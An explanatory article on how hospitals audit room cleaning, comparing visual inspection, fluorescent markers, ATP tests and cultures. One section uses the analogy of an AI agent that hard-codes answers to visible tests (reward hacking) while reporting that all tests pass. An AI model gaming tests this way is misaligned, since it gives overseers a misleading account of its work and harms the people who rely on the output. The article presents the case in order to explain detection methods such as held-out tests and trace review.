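# Checking that work was really done: hospital cleaning audits and AI agents

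## Why passing a check can differ from doing the work

Terminal cleaning is the full cleaning of a hospital room after one patient leaves and before the next arrives. Hospitals audit it because the next patient, and often the supervisor, cannot tell whether it was done properly. Cleaning staff (called environmental services in US papers) usually know what a supervisor will look at, and a room can pass inspection with some surfaces unwiped. People who give work to AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps with tools, such as running code or reading files, and it can pass tests of its work without having done the task. Hospitals have worked on their version of the problem for longer, and it is easier to picture.

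*Environmental Cleaning Procedures*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for hospitals with limited resources, describes how to clean a room after a patient is discharged. The cleaner removes used cups and dishes, strips the linen, inspects the blinds and curtains, and sends reusable equipment away for its own cleaning. The cleaner then cleans every surface, including those that were out of reach while the patient was in the room, such as the mattress, the bed frame, the tops of shelves and the vents. The sink has to be scrubbed, and the floor is cleaned last because dirt falls. Throughout, the cleaner works around the room in a fixed direction to avoid missing anything, and uses a cloth wet enough to keep disinfectant on each surface for its contact time, which is how long it needs to work.

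Hospital cleaning combines two jobs, as Browne and Mitchell (2023) explain in *Multimodal environmental cleaning strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections*. Cleaning removes dirt and grease by wiping. Disinfection kills or reduces the germs that remain, and it may fail where dirt is still in the way.

High-touch surfaces, which patients and staff touch often, matter more than others. They include bed rails, call buttons and door handles. Germs travel from surfaces to patients largely by hand, according to CDC's *E. Environmental Services* (2003), a chapter of its guidelines on infection control. For example, a nurse may grip the bed rail and then adjust a drip. Many hospital germs also survive for a long time on dry surfaces, so the hand may pick up germs that a previous patient left behind. Patients have a higher risk of infection if the previous occupant of their room was infected,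 which Browne and Mitchell count among the strongest evidence that rooms transmit disease.

A supervisor inspecting a hospital room after cleaning can see that the bed is made, the bin is empty and the floor shines. *APSIC guidelines for environmental hygiene* (Apisarnthanarak, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations for hospitals in Asia and the Pacific, calls this standard of visual appearance "hotel clean". "Hospital clean" adds disinfection, more frequent cleaning and auditing. The supervisor can confirm from the doorway that the room is hotel clean. The rest is harder to confirm, because a bed rail with no visible dirt looks the same before and after wiping. Nobody can see afterwards whether the cleaner wiped the call button, whether the cloth was fresh, or how long the surface stayed wet.

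The supervisor's visual inspection is a visible check, meaning the worker can see or predict what will be checked. A covert audit is one whose timing, place or content the worker does not know while working. In practice, a check can be partly visible and partly covert. An unannounced inspection, for example, hides the time of the check, but everyone still knows that inspectors look for dust.

### Four ways of checking a room

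The cheapest method is visual inspection. After the clean, someone walks through the room, perhaps runs a gloved hand along a ledge, and scores what they find. NHS England's *National Standards of Healthcare Cleanliness 2025*, the current rules for English hospitals, uses this method for its main audit. The auditor passes or fails each item, room by room, and the target for an intensive care unit is 98%. Visual inspection detects visible dirt, is quick enough to cover a whole hospital, and lets the supervisor talk to the cleaner on the spot, but two supervisors may well disagree about the same ledge.

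A fluorescent marker is a small dab of gel or powder that glows under ultraviolet light and comes off when someone wipes the surface with a damp cloth. The auditor puts marks on chosen objects before the clean and returns afterwards with a lamp. A mark that still glows means that nobody wiped that spot, or not hard enough. Guh and Carling (2010), in *Options for Evaluating Environmental Cleaning*, a toolkit that CDC issued for hospitals, turn the marks into a thoroughness score, the share of checked surfaces that count as cleaned:

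$$\text{thoroughness score} = \frac{\text{objects cleaned}}{\text{objects checked}} \times 100$$

If 14 of 20 marked objects are dark under the lamp, the room scores 70%. Each marker shows only whether the spot under it was wiped, not whether germs remain. A cleaner can also pass the check by spot cleaning, which means wiping only the marked spot.

The ATP test measures organic residue by detecting adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule found in living cells. The auditor swabs a set area of the surface, mixes the swab with an enzyme that makes ATP give off light, and reads the brightness on a handheld meter. A low reading usually goes with few bacteria, but Guh and Carling point out that a high one is ambiguous because food, skin and dead bacteria leave ATP too. Strong bleach may also dim the light. Different makers' meters use scales that vary more than tenfold, so a reading from one hospital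 may mean little in another.

The fourth method is the colony count. The auditor swabs the surface, or presses a plate of growth jelly against it, and a laboratory counts the bacterial colonies that grow. The count detects only living bacteria that can grow on that plate. CDC calls such cultures the only direct measurement of microbial contamination after cleaning, but advises against using them routinely. They are expensive and need a laboratory, and results take more than 48 hours, by which time another patient may well be in the bed.

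### Step, result and purpose

When people ask whether a hospital room "passed", they combine three questions that are more useful kept separate: did the cleaner carry out the step, is the result good, and did the cleaning achieve its purpose of reducing infections?

The marker shows whether someone wiped one spot on one object. ATP tests and colony counts measure how clean the surface is. Visual inspection also checks the result, in a weak sense, although CDC groups it with the marker as a method for judging cleaning practice. That seems generous, because an inspector can't tell whether someone wiped a spotless ledge or it never got dirty.

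A surface can pass a marker check and fail a culture, or the reverse. A cleaner who wipes a bed rail with a nearly dry cloth, or dries it before the disinfectant has had time to work, may remove the mark but leave living bacteria. Guh and Carling warn that a surface with good disinfection but poor wiping may fail the marker check and pass a culture. They also say that judging a cleaner's practice with ATP tests or cultures requires a reading before the clean as well as after, because a surface that carried few bacteria to begin with will pass a culture even if nobody touched it.

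Watching a cleaner at work reveals far more detail than any mark, including the order of work, the cloths and the products. But people tend to work differently when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). CDC describes such observation as "more of an assessment of knowledge than actual practice". A cleaner who does everything right under observation has shown that she knows how to clean, but the auditor still doesn't know what she did in the previous room.

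None of these methods measures whether cleaning achieves its purpose of preventing infections. For that, a hospital has to count infections, and CDC tells US hospitals to use infection surveillance alongside cleaning audits when they judge a cleaning programme. But an infection count can't show whether a particular room was cleaned well on a particular afternoon. Patients also catch infections from unwashed hands, from the air and from bacteria they brought in themselves, so the count can rise despite excellent cleaning or fall despite bad cleaning. To learn whether cleaning is preventing infections, a hospital needs data from many patients over a long time and a way to account for everything else that changed.

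NHS England's standards distinguish between two kinds of audit. A "technical" audit scores how clean the area looks, while an "efficacy" audit has someone observe the cleaning itself, including the colour of the cloths used. Only the technical score counts towards the star rating that patients see on the ward, so a ward could in principle hold five stars despite poor cleaning practice.

### How official advice came to include monitoring

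Hospitals inspected their rooms long before any agency told them to. England's first national cleanliness standards date from 2001 and were revised in 2003, in 2004, and again in the National Patient Safety Agency's *The national specifications for cleanliness in the NHS* (2007). In the United States, CDC told hospitals in a 2003 guideline to clean high-touch surfaces more often than floors and ceilings. It repeated this in its *Summary of Recommendations* (2006) for controlling drug-resistant organisms, and in the same year added that hospitals should monitor the work and "supervise and inspect cleaning performance". Carling, Parry and Olmstead (2023), who trace this history in *Environmental approaches to controlling Clostridioides difficile infection in healthcare settings*, object that such inspection is subjective, occasional and focused on finding faults, so it gives a poor picture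 of everyday cleaning.

The main change came with Guh and Carling's 2010 toolkit, which set out two levels of programme. At the basic level, a hospital trains its cleaning staff, defines who cleans what and checks their competence. At the advanced level, it also measures the thoroughness of terminal cleaning by an objective method, covertly or with the staff's knowledge, at least three times a year. Guh and Carling acknowledged that there was no standard method for measuring how clean a surface was or for deciding what level of contamination was too high.

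In 2020, CDC extended the advice with a guide for hospitals with limited resources and a separate list of core components for US hospitals. Carling and colleagues read the guide as ruling out the ATP test for judging cleaning performance, but CDC's text is milder than that. Although the guide lists serious weaknesses of the test, CDC's companion chapter on running a cleaning programme gives it as an example of the objective methods to prefer where money allows, and the core components name it alongside fluorescent markers. Philip Carling disclosed in the 2010 toolkit that he owned a patent on a fluorescent marking system, which competes with the ATP test.

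NHS England added efficacy audits in its *National Standards of Healthcare Cleanliness 2021* and kept them in the 2025 version, which suggests ultraviolet gels and ATP tests to support the visual audit. Apisarnthanarak and colleagues, in the most recent of these guidelines, ask for visual assessment "and/or" fluorescent marking. So monitoring is now standard advice, but a hospital that checks only by eye can still meet some current guidelines.

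### The same gap in the work of AI agents

People who give a programming job to an AI agent tend to accept the work if the tests pass and the agent says in its closing report that the job is done. A test is a short program that runs the new code on an input and compares the output with the right answer. The test files are often in the same folder as the code, where the agent can open them, so they are a visible check. The closing report is closer to the cleaning log that CDC wants hospitals to keep, in which the cleaner enters the room, the date and the type of clean, and signs. Both records are useful, but they are the worker's own account of the work.

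Suppose a library's software miscounts how many days books are overdue, and the librarian asks an agent to fix it. The test file contains four pairs of dates, each with the correct number of days. The agent could write code that calculates the interval between any two dates, or code that recognises those four pairs and returns the stored answers. Both versions pass every test, so the agent could truthfully report "all tests pass" for either. But the second version will charge the wrong fine to the next borrower whose dates are not among the four pairs.

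AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means meeting the measure used to score a task without doing what the task was for. The remedies resemble covert audits. A held-out test checks the finished work on cases the agent could not see while working, such as a hundred further pairs of dates. A planted item is something with a known answer that the auditor hides in the work and that only a worker who did the work would handle correctly. If the job is to read 300 invoices and list the errors, the auditor might add one invoice with a wrong total and see whether it appears on the list. Auditors can also check the trace, the record of what an agent read, ran and wrote during a task.

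The three questions also apply fairly well to AI agents. The trace can help show whether the agent did the step, such as opening all 300 invoices. The held-out test is evidence about the result, and only the library's fines over the following months are evidence of whether the work achieved its purpose.

### Why work goes undone

A failed check often has causes other than cheating. Cleaners may be rushed because another patient is waiting for the bed. CDC tells US hospitals to set minimum cleaning times, share them with the people who allocate beds, and back cleaning staff who insist on them, which suggests that staff are sometimes hurried. Duties may also be unclear. If nurses and cleaners each think the other group is responsible for a ventilator's control panel, nobody wipes it. NHS England warns that patient equipment in particular can "fall through the gaps". A new cleaner may never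 have learned that the call button needs cleaning, or may have been trained in a language she reads badly. The cleaning cloths may also have run out.

And some people do skip the work and sign the log.

When an area scores badly, NHS England tells managers to look into staffing hours, the timing of the clean, equipment, access to the room and training, as well as whether the staff are competent. Problems with any of these can produce the same 70% score. Similarly, a failed test doesn't show why an AI agent failed. The request may have been ambiguous, a tool may have broken halfway through, a file may have been locked, or the agent may have fitted its code to the tests it could read. To find the cause, the auditor has to check the rota and talk to the cleaner, or read the agent's trace.

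## How far a clean-looking room can be trusted

Researchers test visual inspection by checking surfaces in several ways after cleaning and comparing the scores. In most of these studies, inspectors passed more surfaces than laboratory tests did, but in one careful study they passed fewer. A surface that looks clean may never have been wiped, or it may still have bacteria on it after wiping. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence of one failure as evidence of the other.

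### Rooms that passed by eye and failed other tests

In one of the early comparisons, a Cardiff team surveyed up to 113 surfaces in an operating theatre and a ward, then used the results to choose sites to check before and after routine cleaning for 14 days (Griffith, Cooper and colleagues, 2000, *An Evaluation of Hospital Cleaning Regimes and Standards Using ATP Bioluminescence*). After cleaning, 82% of the sites passed a visual check, but only 30% passed a colony count and 24% an ATP test. Because of how they were chosen, the sites may have been dirtier than the average surface.

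Official checks of British hospitals in those years were visual. In *Monitoring the effectiveness of cleaning in four British hospitals*, Cooper, Griffith and colleagues (2007) argue that most of these checks should be called inspections rather than audits, because the checkers looked at surfaces, ignored how staff had cleaned them, and often had little guidance on what counted as clean.

*Effectiveness of Surface Cleaning and Disinfection in a Brazilian Healthcare Facility* (Santos-Junior, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit of four UK hospitals that found an even wider gap than the Cardiff one. Auditors checked kitchenettes, bathrooms and beds on surgical and children's wards straight after terminal cleaning. Their visual checks passed 90% of surfaces on the surgical wards and 100% on the children's wards. No surfaces passed the ATP test, and 10% passed by culture. The ATP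 result is hard to use, because an auditor can't tell a good clean from a bad one with a limit that every surface fails.

Much of the early British work also came from one research group. Griffith, Cooper and Malik co-wrote a series of papers, including *Use of audit tools to evaluate the efficacy of cleaning systems in hospitals* (2003), and studies by the same group tend to share methods and limitations.

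Luick and colleagues reported a much smaller gap in *Diagnostic assessment of different environmental cleaning monitoring methods* (2013). According to Santos-Junior and colleagues, 93% of the study's 250 surfaces passed visual inspection after terminal cleaning, 87% passed culture and 76% passed the ATP test. Visual inspection was still the most lenient method, but its pass rate was only six percentage points higher than that of culture.

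Even before cleaning, 86% of those surfaces would have passed a visual inspection. Cleaning raised the visual score by seven points, the ATP score by 23 and the culture score by 28. So you can't tell from a visual score of around 90% whether the surfaces were cleaned thoroughly or not at all.

In *Comparison of Fluorescent Marker Systems with 2 Quantitative Methods*, Boyce, Havill and colleagues (2011) compared fluorescent markers, colony counts and ATP tests on more surfaces than the other studies here, but did not report visual inspection. They marked five high-touch surfaces in each of 100 rooms in a Connecticut hospital before terminal cleaning, and took colony counts and ATP readings before and after. Cleaners had cleaned 76% of the 500 surfaces according to the marker, while 77% were clean by colony count and 45% by ATP test.

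The near-identical marker and culture scores are misleading because the two methods did not identify the same surfaces as clean. Some surfaces that were contaminated before cleaning passed the marker check but still failed the colony count or the ATP test. Boyce and colleagues concluded that markers are useful for measuring how often cleaners wipe a surface, but did not recommend them as a test for bacteria.

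### A hospital where inspectors were stricter than the laboratory

In *Effectiveness of visual inspection compared with non-microbiologic methods*, Snyder, Holyoak and colleagues (2013) used all four methods on the same surfaces at a large teaching hospital in Boston, and their results conflict with the British ones.

The researchers put a one-centimetre circle of fluorescent gel on each of 15 high-touch surfaces, such as the bed rail, call button and toilet flush handle, in clean, empty rooms. After a patient had stayed and left, the cleaning staff, who did not know about the study, did the terminal clean. Before the next patient arrived, two trained observers looked for the marks under ultraviolet light, inspected each whole surface by eye, and swabbed small areas beside the mark for the ATP test and the culture. The researchers marked 50 rooms, but new patients moved into 30 of them before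 the observers could check. The other 20 rooms provided 290 surfaces with a result from every method.

A surface passed the visual check if it was free of dust, tape or tape residue, hair, moisture and anything else visible. It passed the marker check if the gel was completely gone, and the culture if the swab grew no more than five colonies. The paper's text gives the passing ATP reading as *above* 250 relative light units (RLU, the meter's brightness scale), which is backwards. The median reading was 130.5 and 66% of surfaces were rated clean, which is possible only if low readings passed. Santos-Junior and colleagues use the same limit, but with 250 or less as acceptable.

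Culture tests found 72% of the surfaces clean, compared with 66% for the ATP test, 57% for the inspectors and 49% for the marker. A hospital that relied on the inspectors would have thought its rooms were dirtier than the cultures showed.

Overall pass rates don't show whether a method passes the right surfaces. An inspector could pass 72% of surfaces, the same share that were clean by culture, and still pass the wrong ones. Snyder and colleagues therefore used the culture as the reference and counted how often each method agreed with it. The inspectors passed 126 of the 209 surfaces that were clean by culture and failed 42 of the 81 that were dirty.

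$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{126}{209} = 60\% \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{42}{81} = 52\%$$

Sensitivity here means the share of clean surfaces that the method classifies as clean, and specificity means the share of dirty surfaces that it classifies as dirty. Neither is informative alone, because an inspector who passed every surface would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

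Suppose instead that she passed 57% of surfaces at random. She would pass about 57% of the clean ones and fail about 43% of the dirty ones, and the two figures would add up to 100. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, so guessing scores 0 and perfect sorting scores 100.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score above chance | Share of passed surfaces that were clean by culture |
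|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 60% | 52% | 12 | 76% |
| Fluorescent marker | 51% | 56% | 7 | 75% |
| ATP test | 70% | 44% | 15 | 77% |

All three scores are close to what guessing would produce, and the last column shows the practical effect. Before inspection, any surface in these rooms had a 72% chance of being clean by culture. Once it had passed, the chance rose only to 76%.

The order of the three methods means little because each score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way by a standard calculation. The true margin is probably wider, since surfaces in the same room share a cleaner. Snyder and colleagues conclude that hospitals may prefer inspection because it performed as well as the commercial methods, costs less, and checks what patients see. But matching the commercial methods is weak evidence for inspection, since both were barely better than chance at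 predicting the culture.

The ATP test has also done badly outside Boston. *Comparison between two methods of cleaning and disinfection of digital pulse oximeters*, a study in primary care, reports similarly poor performance and cites an earlier comparison by Furlan and colleagues in a Brazilian outpatient clinic. Furlan's team searched their own data for the ATP limit that best matched the culture results. Even at that limit, sensitivity was 53.3% and specificity 66.7%, a score of 20.

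### Why the results disagree

| Share of surfaces that passed after cleaning | By eye | Marker | ATP test | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | 82% | – | 24% | 30% |
| Four UK hospitals, from Santos-Junior and colleagues | 90–100% | – | 0% | 10% |
| Luick and colleagues, from Santos-Junior and colleagues | 93% | – | 76% | 87% |
| Boyce and colleagues | – | 76% | 45% | 77% |
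| Snyder and colleagues | 57% | 49% | 66% | 72% |

The visual scores range from 57% to 100%, and some of that variation must come from differences between inspectors. The Boston observers worked in pairs, had a list of faults, and knew that their purpose was to inspect. They failed 31 surfaces for tape or tape residue, which may look bad without carrying many bacteria. They also counted moisture as a fault on eight surfaces, though somebody may have just disinfected them. A supervisor with 20 rooms to check would probably have passed many of these surfaces.

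Inspectors can also fail a surface for faults that cleaning can't fix. In a study on a ward in Brazil, Santos-Junior and colleagues counted scratches, cracks and peeling paint as unclean, and found that about as many surfaces failed visual inspection after cleaning as before. They attribute some of those failures to the state of the furniture.

The culture and ATP scores vary even more, and they depend on the limit used. *Clean to Prevent, Monitor to Protect* (Santella, Donato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of cleaning checks and found ATP limits from 50 to 500 RLU. Some of that spread comes from manufacturers using different scales, and some from choices about how strict to be. The 250 limit comes from a 2008 study, summarised in Infection Control Today, which proposed it as a stricter replacement for 500 after showing that improved cleaning could routinely meet it. The limit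 therefore reflects what good cleaning can achieve. *Environmental Cleaning for the Prevention of Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Leas, Sullivan and Han, 2015), a review for the US government, reported that nobody had validated an ATP limit against patients' risk of infection.

Changing the ATP meter and its pass limit can even reverse which method is stricter. The ATP test was much stricter than the marker in Connecticut but more lenient in Boston. It was also more lenient in a 2025 study, *Assessing and upgrading the cleanliness of the emergency department*, where two rounds of improvement raised the marker score by 18 points from a baseline of only 50%. The ATP score rose by six points because it started much closer to the maximum.

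Sampling technique has a similar effect on cultures. The Boston limit of five colonies from about 26 square centimetres is probably less strict than it looks beside the common benchmark of 2.5 colonies per square centimetre, which would allow about 65. The team sampled an irregular surface with a water-moistened cotton swab, allowed only 24 hours of growth before the count, and expected to collect fewer bacteria than other techniques would. Leas and colleagues cite a comparison in which swabs detected gram-positive cocci, a large group of bacteria, 54% of the time and contact plates 70% of the time. For gram-negative bacteria the swabs did better, 74% to 43%.

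Many surfaces also pass a culture test before anyone wipes them. In Luick and colleagues' study, 59% did. In *What are the microbial burden and potential pathogens on hospital surfaces* (Legeay, Lemarié and Eveillard, 2026), about 70% of samples taken before the daily clean in a French university hospital were already within 2.5 colonies per square centimetre. If a cleaner skips one of these surfaces, the marker shows that it was missed but the culture test still passes, which helps to explain why the two methods agree so poorly.

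In the Boston figures for single objects, the marks were gone from only six of 20 bed rails, yet the rails averaged 1.5 colonies, the lowest of all 15 surfaces. The marks were gone from 15 of 20 call buttons, which averaged 38.7 colonies, although a few very dirty buttons may account for most of that. Judged by the marker, staff cleaned the call buttons better than the bed rails, even though the rails had far fewer colonies on average.

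The marker and the ATP test also disagreed on 47% of the Boston surfaces. Two unrelated methods with the same pass rates would have disagreed on about 50%. Inspection disagreed less often with either method, on 37% of surfaces with the marker and 36% with the ATP test.

Burnham, Shives and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of percent positive agreement between fluorescent marker and ATPase*, reached a more reassuring conclusion in a St Louis intensive care unit. They had staff re-clean each object until it passed one test, then applied the other, and found no significant difference between the two tests across 26 rooms. This is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable. They planned for enough rooms to detect a difference of 30 percentage points, so they could easily have missed one of 15. Their two agreement figures, 73.8% and 85.8%, are also exactly the shares of objects that passed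 the first test at the first attempt, which makes it doubtful that the figures measure agreement.

### Unwiped surfaces and dirty surfaces

Inspectors may overstate wiping by passing surfaces that nobody wiped, or overstate cleanliness by passing surfaces with too much residue or too many bacteria. Either can happen without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

Most of the evidence on wiping suggests that inspectors pass more objects than cleaners have wiped. *Evaluating environment cleanliness using two approaches* (Mitchell, Wilson and Wells, 2015) reports a year of audits from 12 Tasmanian hospitals. For the eight most frequently touched objects, inspectors passed 95.9%, while the marker showed that cleaners had wiped 82.8%.

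The Tasmanian gap may be smaller than usual. The hospitals ran an awareness campaign for cleaning staff at the start, supervisors helped choose the rooms, and nobody tried to keep the audits secret, so cleaners may well have noticed them. Scores are often far lower when auditors place marks without telling staff. Carling and colleagues, for example, recorded 42% to 56% in three hospitals in 2006. In Tasmania, however, the 290 marker audits and 232 visual inspections were done in separate rounds and did not always cover the same objects, which could explain part of the gap.

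The Boston study avoids this weakness because its observers inspected and marked the same objects. They judged 165 surfaces clean by eye and found the gel mark gone from 143, and the two methods gave different results for 108. These totals mean that 65 of the 165 clean-looking surfaces, or 39%, still had some gel on them. The gel had been there for the patient's whole stay, so neither the daily cleaning nor the terminal clean had removed it all. Some of the 65 may have been wiped lightly, because the team counted a partly removed mark as a failure.

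Another 43 surfaces looked dirty although the mark had gone. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores were similar, at 57% by eye and 49% by marker. A manager who compared only those totals might not realise that inspection had misjudged more than a third of the surfaces.

There is also a simpler reason to expect this error in any hospital. As Leas and colleagues note, looking at a surface afterwards can't establish whether anyone cleaned it. The direction of the error is therefore well supported, but its size depends on how dirty the surfaces were beforehand and how strict the inspectors are. Only the Boston study measures the size of the error surface by surface, and it covers 20 rooms in one hospital.

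Whether inspectors overstate cleanliness depends on the test they are compared with. They were more lenient than the ATP test in the British studies and in Luick's, but stricter in Boston. Santos-Junior and colleagues also cite a Brazilian intensive care unit where 20% of samples failed visual inspection, close to the 16% that failed a culture for *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital infections, but far below the 80% that failed the ATP test. Compared with general colony counts, inspectors overstated cleanliness by 80 percentage points or more in the UK audit and by six in Luick's study, but understated it by 15 in Boston.

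Even harsh inspectors pass some dirty surfaces. In Boston, 39 of the 165 surfaces that looked clean (24%) grew more than five colonies. *The role of ATP bioluminescence in monitoring surface hygiene in hospital settings*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Chen and colleagues inspected over 500 surfaces in Taiwanese hospitals. More than 30% of the surfaces they rated clean by eye exceeded 250 RLU, and 15% grew bacteria.

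A newer technique reveals residue that inspectors can't see. In *Assessing the effectiveness of hospital cleaning using fluorescence*, Fieldhouse, Bastaki and colleagues (2025) searched for residue with the torches that forensic scientists use to find body fluids. These torches need no gel, because many substances glow on their own under strong blue or ultraviolet light. NHS staff inspected 39 items in two hospitals after patients had left and cleaners had finished, and passed all of them. The researchers then used the torches and found glowing residue on every surface they could examine.

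This is less alarming than it sounds, because the residue could have been soap, hand cream or the cleaning fluid itself as well as saliva or urine, and the torch can't distinguish them. The researchers swabbed 197 glowing spots and found that 43% exceeded the local ATP limit of 50 RLU, compared with 29% of swabs from adjacent areas that did not glow. Because every item in the study had passed inspection, the results also can't show how well inspectors tell clean items from dirty ones. They do show how much an inspector can miss, and where. For example, the undersides of overbed tables had more residue than the tops.

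Legeay and colleagues looked for both better wiping and a reduction in bacteria. They marked surfaces in randomly chosen rooms, took separate samples for bacteria before and after the daily clean, and gave half of the cleaning staff two days of training. The share of marks removed rose from 40.3% to 62.8%. The average colony count after cleaning fell from 20.4 to 16.9 per plate, and the share of plates above 2.5 colonies per square centimetre fell from 17.4% to 10.9%, but neither fall was statistically significant.

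Wiping may still make a difference, because with about 170 samples before the training and about 170 after, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. Across the whole study, cleaning cut the share of surfaces above the limit from 29.8% to 14.2%. But the share with a potentially harmful species barely changed after the training, from 13.4% to 12.7%. Legeay and colleagues suggest that a microfibre cloth may lift the gel without enough rubbing to remove the bacteria, and wonder whether the disinfectant worked well enough. A hospital that improves its marker score has better evidence that surfaces were wiped, but it needs cultures to find out whether they carry fewer bacteria.

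### Matching the measure to the question

Visual inspection suits visible faults, such as stains, dust, overflowing bins and mattresses too torn to disinfect properly. It is the only one of the four methods that checks what patients notice. For routine checks, Snyder and colleagues would start with visual inspection and add cultures, or genetic tests for a particular germ, when a cluster of infections makes them suspect the room.

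Cultures are the only method here that can identify the species, so they are the one to use when a hospital is looking for a particular germ. In the French study, a high total count was also a warning sign of harmful species, which turned up on 56.3% of surfaces above 2.5 colonies per square centimetre and on 5.9% of those below. Other researchers have looked for this link and not found it. A standard culture can also miss important germs, including viruses and *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea.

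The ATP test is best for comparing residue on the same surface, with the same meter, before and after a clean. The result comes quickly enough for the auditor to show it to the cleaner on the spot. The pulse oximeter study cites a review in which 11 of 14 studies found some correlation between ATP readings and colony counts, although it was poor or incomplete in five of the 11. That may be enough to follow a ward's average over time, but the correlation is too weak to judge a single bed rail by.

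To check whether cleaners wiped a surface, the auditor needs a method that detects wiping. *Methods to evaluate environmental cleanliness in healthcare facilities*, an Australian review, also distinguishes checks on cleaning performance, which show whether staff followed the protocol, from samples of what remains on the surface, which are more relevant to infection risk. Secretly watching the cleaner also works, but it takes an observer's full attention for one room. The marker takes less effort, but a dark spot under the lamp is evidence about only one centimetre of bed rail.

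## Placing hidden marks and deciding how many to check

The marking procedure in CDC's 2010 toolkit comes from work in three Massachusetts hospitals. For *Improved Cleaning of Patient Rooms Using a New Targeting Method* (2006), Carling, Briggs and colleagues made a translucent gel that dries quickly and is hard to notice in ordinary light. The dry gel resists rubbing, so a passing sleeve shouldn't remove it. Once a cleaner has sprayed it with disinfectant, wiping it lightly with a damp cloth for five seconds removes it completely.

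The auditors worked in four steps:

1. They waited until a patient had left and the cleaning staff had finished the terminal clean, then went into the empty room without telling the staff.
2. They put about 0.2 mL of gel on each of 12 standard objects, which made spots about 1.5 cm across.
3. They left the marks in place while at least two more patients stayed in the room, with a terminal clean after each.
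4. After the last of those cleans they shone the lamp on each spot and recorded whether the gel had gone.

Marking a room took less than two minutes, and so did reading it.

*An evaluation of patient area cleaning in 3 hospitals* (Carling, Briggs and colleagues, 2006), a longer paper on the same rooms, lists the 12 objects. In the bathroom they were the sink, the top of the toilet, the flush handle, the handhold beside the toilet and the bedpan cleaner, a device for rinsing bedpans. Around the bed they were the bed rail, call button, telephone, bedside table, tray table and chair. The twelfth was the doorknobs. Some rooms had no chair or no toilet of their own, so rooms had an average of 8.9 marks.

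Cleaners had removed 47% of the 1,404 marks in 157 rooms. The rate was 85–92% for sinks, toilet tops and tray tables, but only 12–17% for doorknobs, toilet handholds and bedpan cleaners. Carling and his co-authors noticed that the well-cleaned objects were ones that people also clean at home. They suspected that staff cleaned competently but didn't realise that a doorknob or a handhold could spread infection. After the hospitals trained their staff, average rates rose from 44–64% to 76–92%. The researchers don't explain why those starting figures differ from the 42–56% they report for the same hospitals.

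With gaps this wide between objects, the total depends heavily on which ones the auditor marks. On the same day and with the same cleaners, an auditor who marked only sinks, toilet tops and tray tables would have reported about 90%, and one who marked only doorknobs, handholds and bedpan cleaners about 15%. The mix can also change unintentionally. Many intensive care rooms, for example, have no private bathroom, so their averages leave out some of the best-cleaned and some of the worst-cleaned objects. Comparing two rounds object by object is therefore safer than comparing their totals.

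### The same result in more hospitals

The three hospitals were within 40 miles of each other and could have been unusual, but *Identifying opportunities to enhance environmental cleaning in 23 acute care hospitals* (Carling, Parry and Von Beheren, 2008) found similar results on a larger scale. Hospitals cleaned 49% of surfaces overall, with individual totals from 35% to 81%. Toilet handholds, bedpan cleaners, light switches and doorknobs each averaged below 30%, but individual hospitals ranged from 0% to 90% on these objects. Some hospitals regularly cleaned objects that others ignored, which suggests that local habit matters more than how hard the objects are to clean.

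Carling, Parry and colleagues (2010), in *Improving environmental hygiene in 27 intensive care units*, reported that 49.5% of 3,532 surfaces had been cleaned, with a range from 9% to 85%.

Philip Carling led all of these studies, and over the same years he acquired a commercial interest in the method. He and his co-authors declared no conflicts in 2006. The intensive care paper mentions patents pending on the marking system, and in the CDC toolkit he disclosed his patent and paid consulting for Ecolab and Steris, which supply hospital cleaning products. Low baseline scores help sell a product that reveals them, so results from other teams are stronger evidence than another study from his own.

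Those results are similar, at 49% in Boston and 40% in France before the training. The pattern across objects was also familiar. Snyder and colleagues found that 19 of 20 toilet seats and 17 of 20 tray tables had been wiped, but only two of 20 doorknobs. The most useful comparison comes from a study without gel by Hayden and colleagues, which Carling and colleagues describe. Trained observers secretly watched cleaners in a single intensive care unit for nine months and saw them clean 48% of the chosen sites.

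### What 47% implies for a single clean

The marks in the 2006 study stayed in place through two or three terminal cleans, and any one of those could have removed them. The 47% therefore flatters each separate clean. To see by how much, let $p$ be the chance that a cleaner wipes a given spot during one terminal clean. If every clean is independent of the one before, a mark survives $k$ cleans with probability $(1-p)^k$. Since 53% of the marks survived,

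$$(1-p)^k = 0.53 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.53^{1/k}$$

For two cleans this gives about 27%, and for three about 19%.

The cleans are probably not independent, though. The same person often cleans the same rooms, and someone who skipped the doorknob on Monday will probably skip it on Thursday. If cleaners wiped only the same 47% of objects every time, each clean would also score 47%. So the figure for one clean probably lies between 19% and 47%.

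Differences between objects raise the single-clean pass rate above the lower end of the range. If a sink passes 90% of the time after two cleans and a bedpan cleaner passes 12%, solving the equation for each object separately gives single-clean rates of 68% and 6%, which average 37%. Pooling the objects first and solving for their average pass rate of 51% gives only 30%. Lasting differences between cleaners would have the same effect.

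But some marks may have come off for other reasons. Staff also cleaned the rooms daily during patients' stays, and a wet hand or a spilled drink could remove a mark. Every mark lost this way makes the terminal cleans look better than they were.

### When and where to place the marks

An auditor who wants to score a single cleaning can mark the room just before the cleaner arrives. Infection control staff at a Los Angeles hospital did this in *Implementation of a novel color additive for bleach disinfectant wipes*, a study of whether dyed disinfectant improves wiping. The gel has little time to wear off, and the auditor can check it the same day. But she has to enter the room after the patient leaves and before the cleaner arrives, when the cleaner is most likely to see her.

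Marking the room before the next patient moves in hides the marks better, which is why Snyder and colleagues chose it. It is also slower and loses data, as with the 30 Boston rooms that filled up before anyone could read the marks. Those rooms may not have been typical, since cleaners are likely to be rushed when the hospital needs a bed back at once. If so, the 20 remaining rooms would make the cleaning look better than it was.

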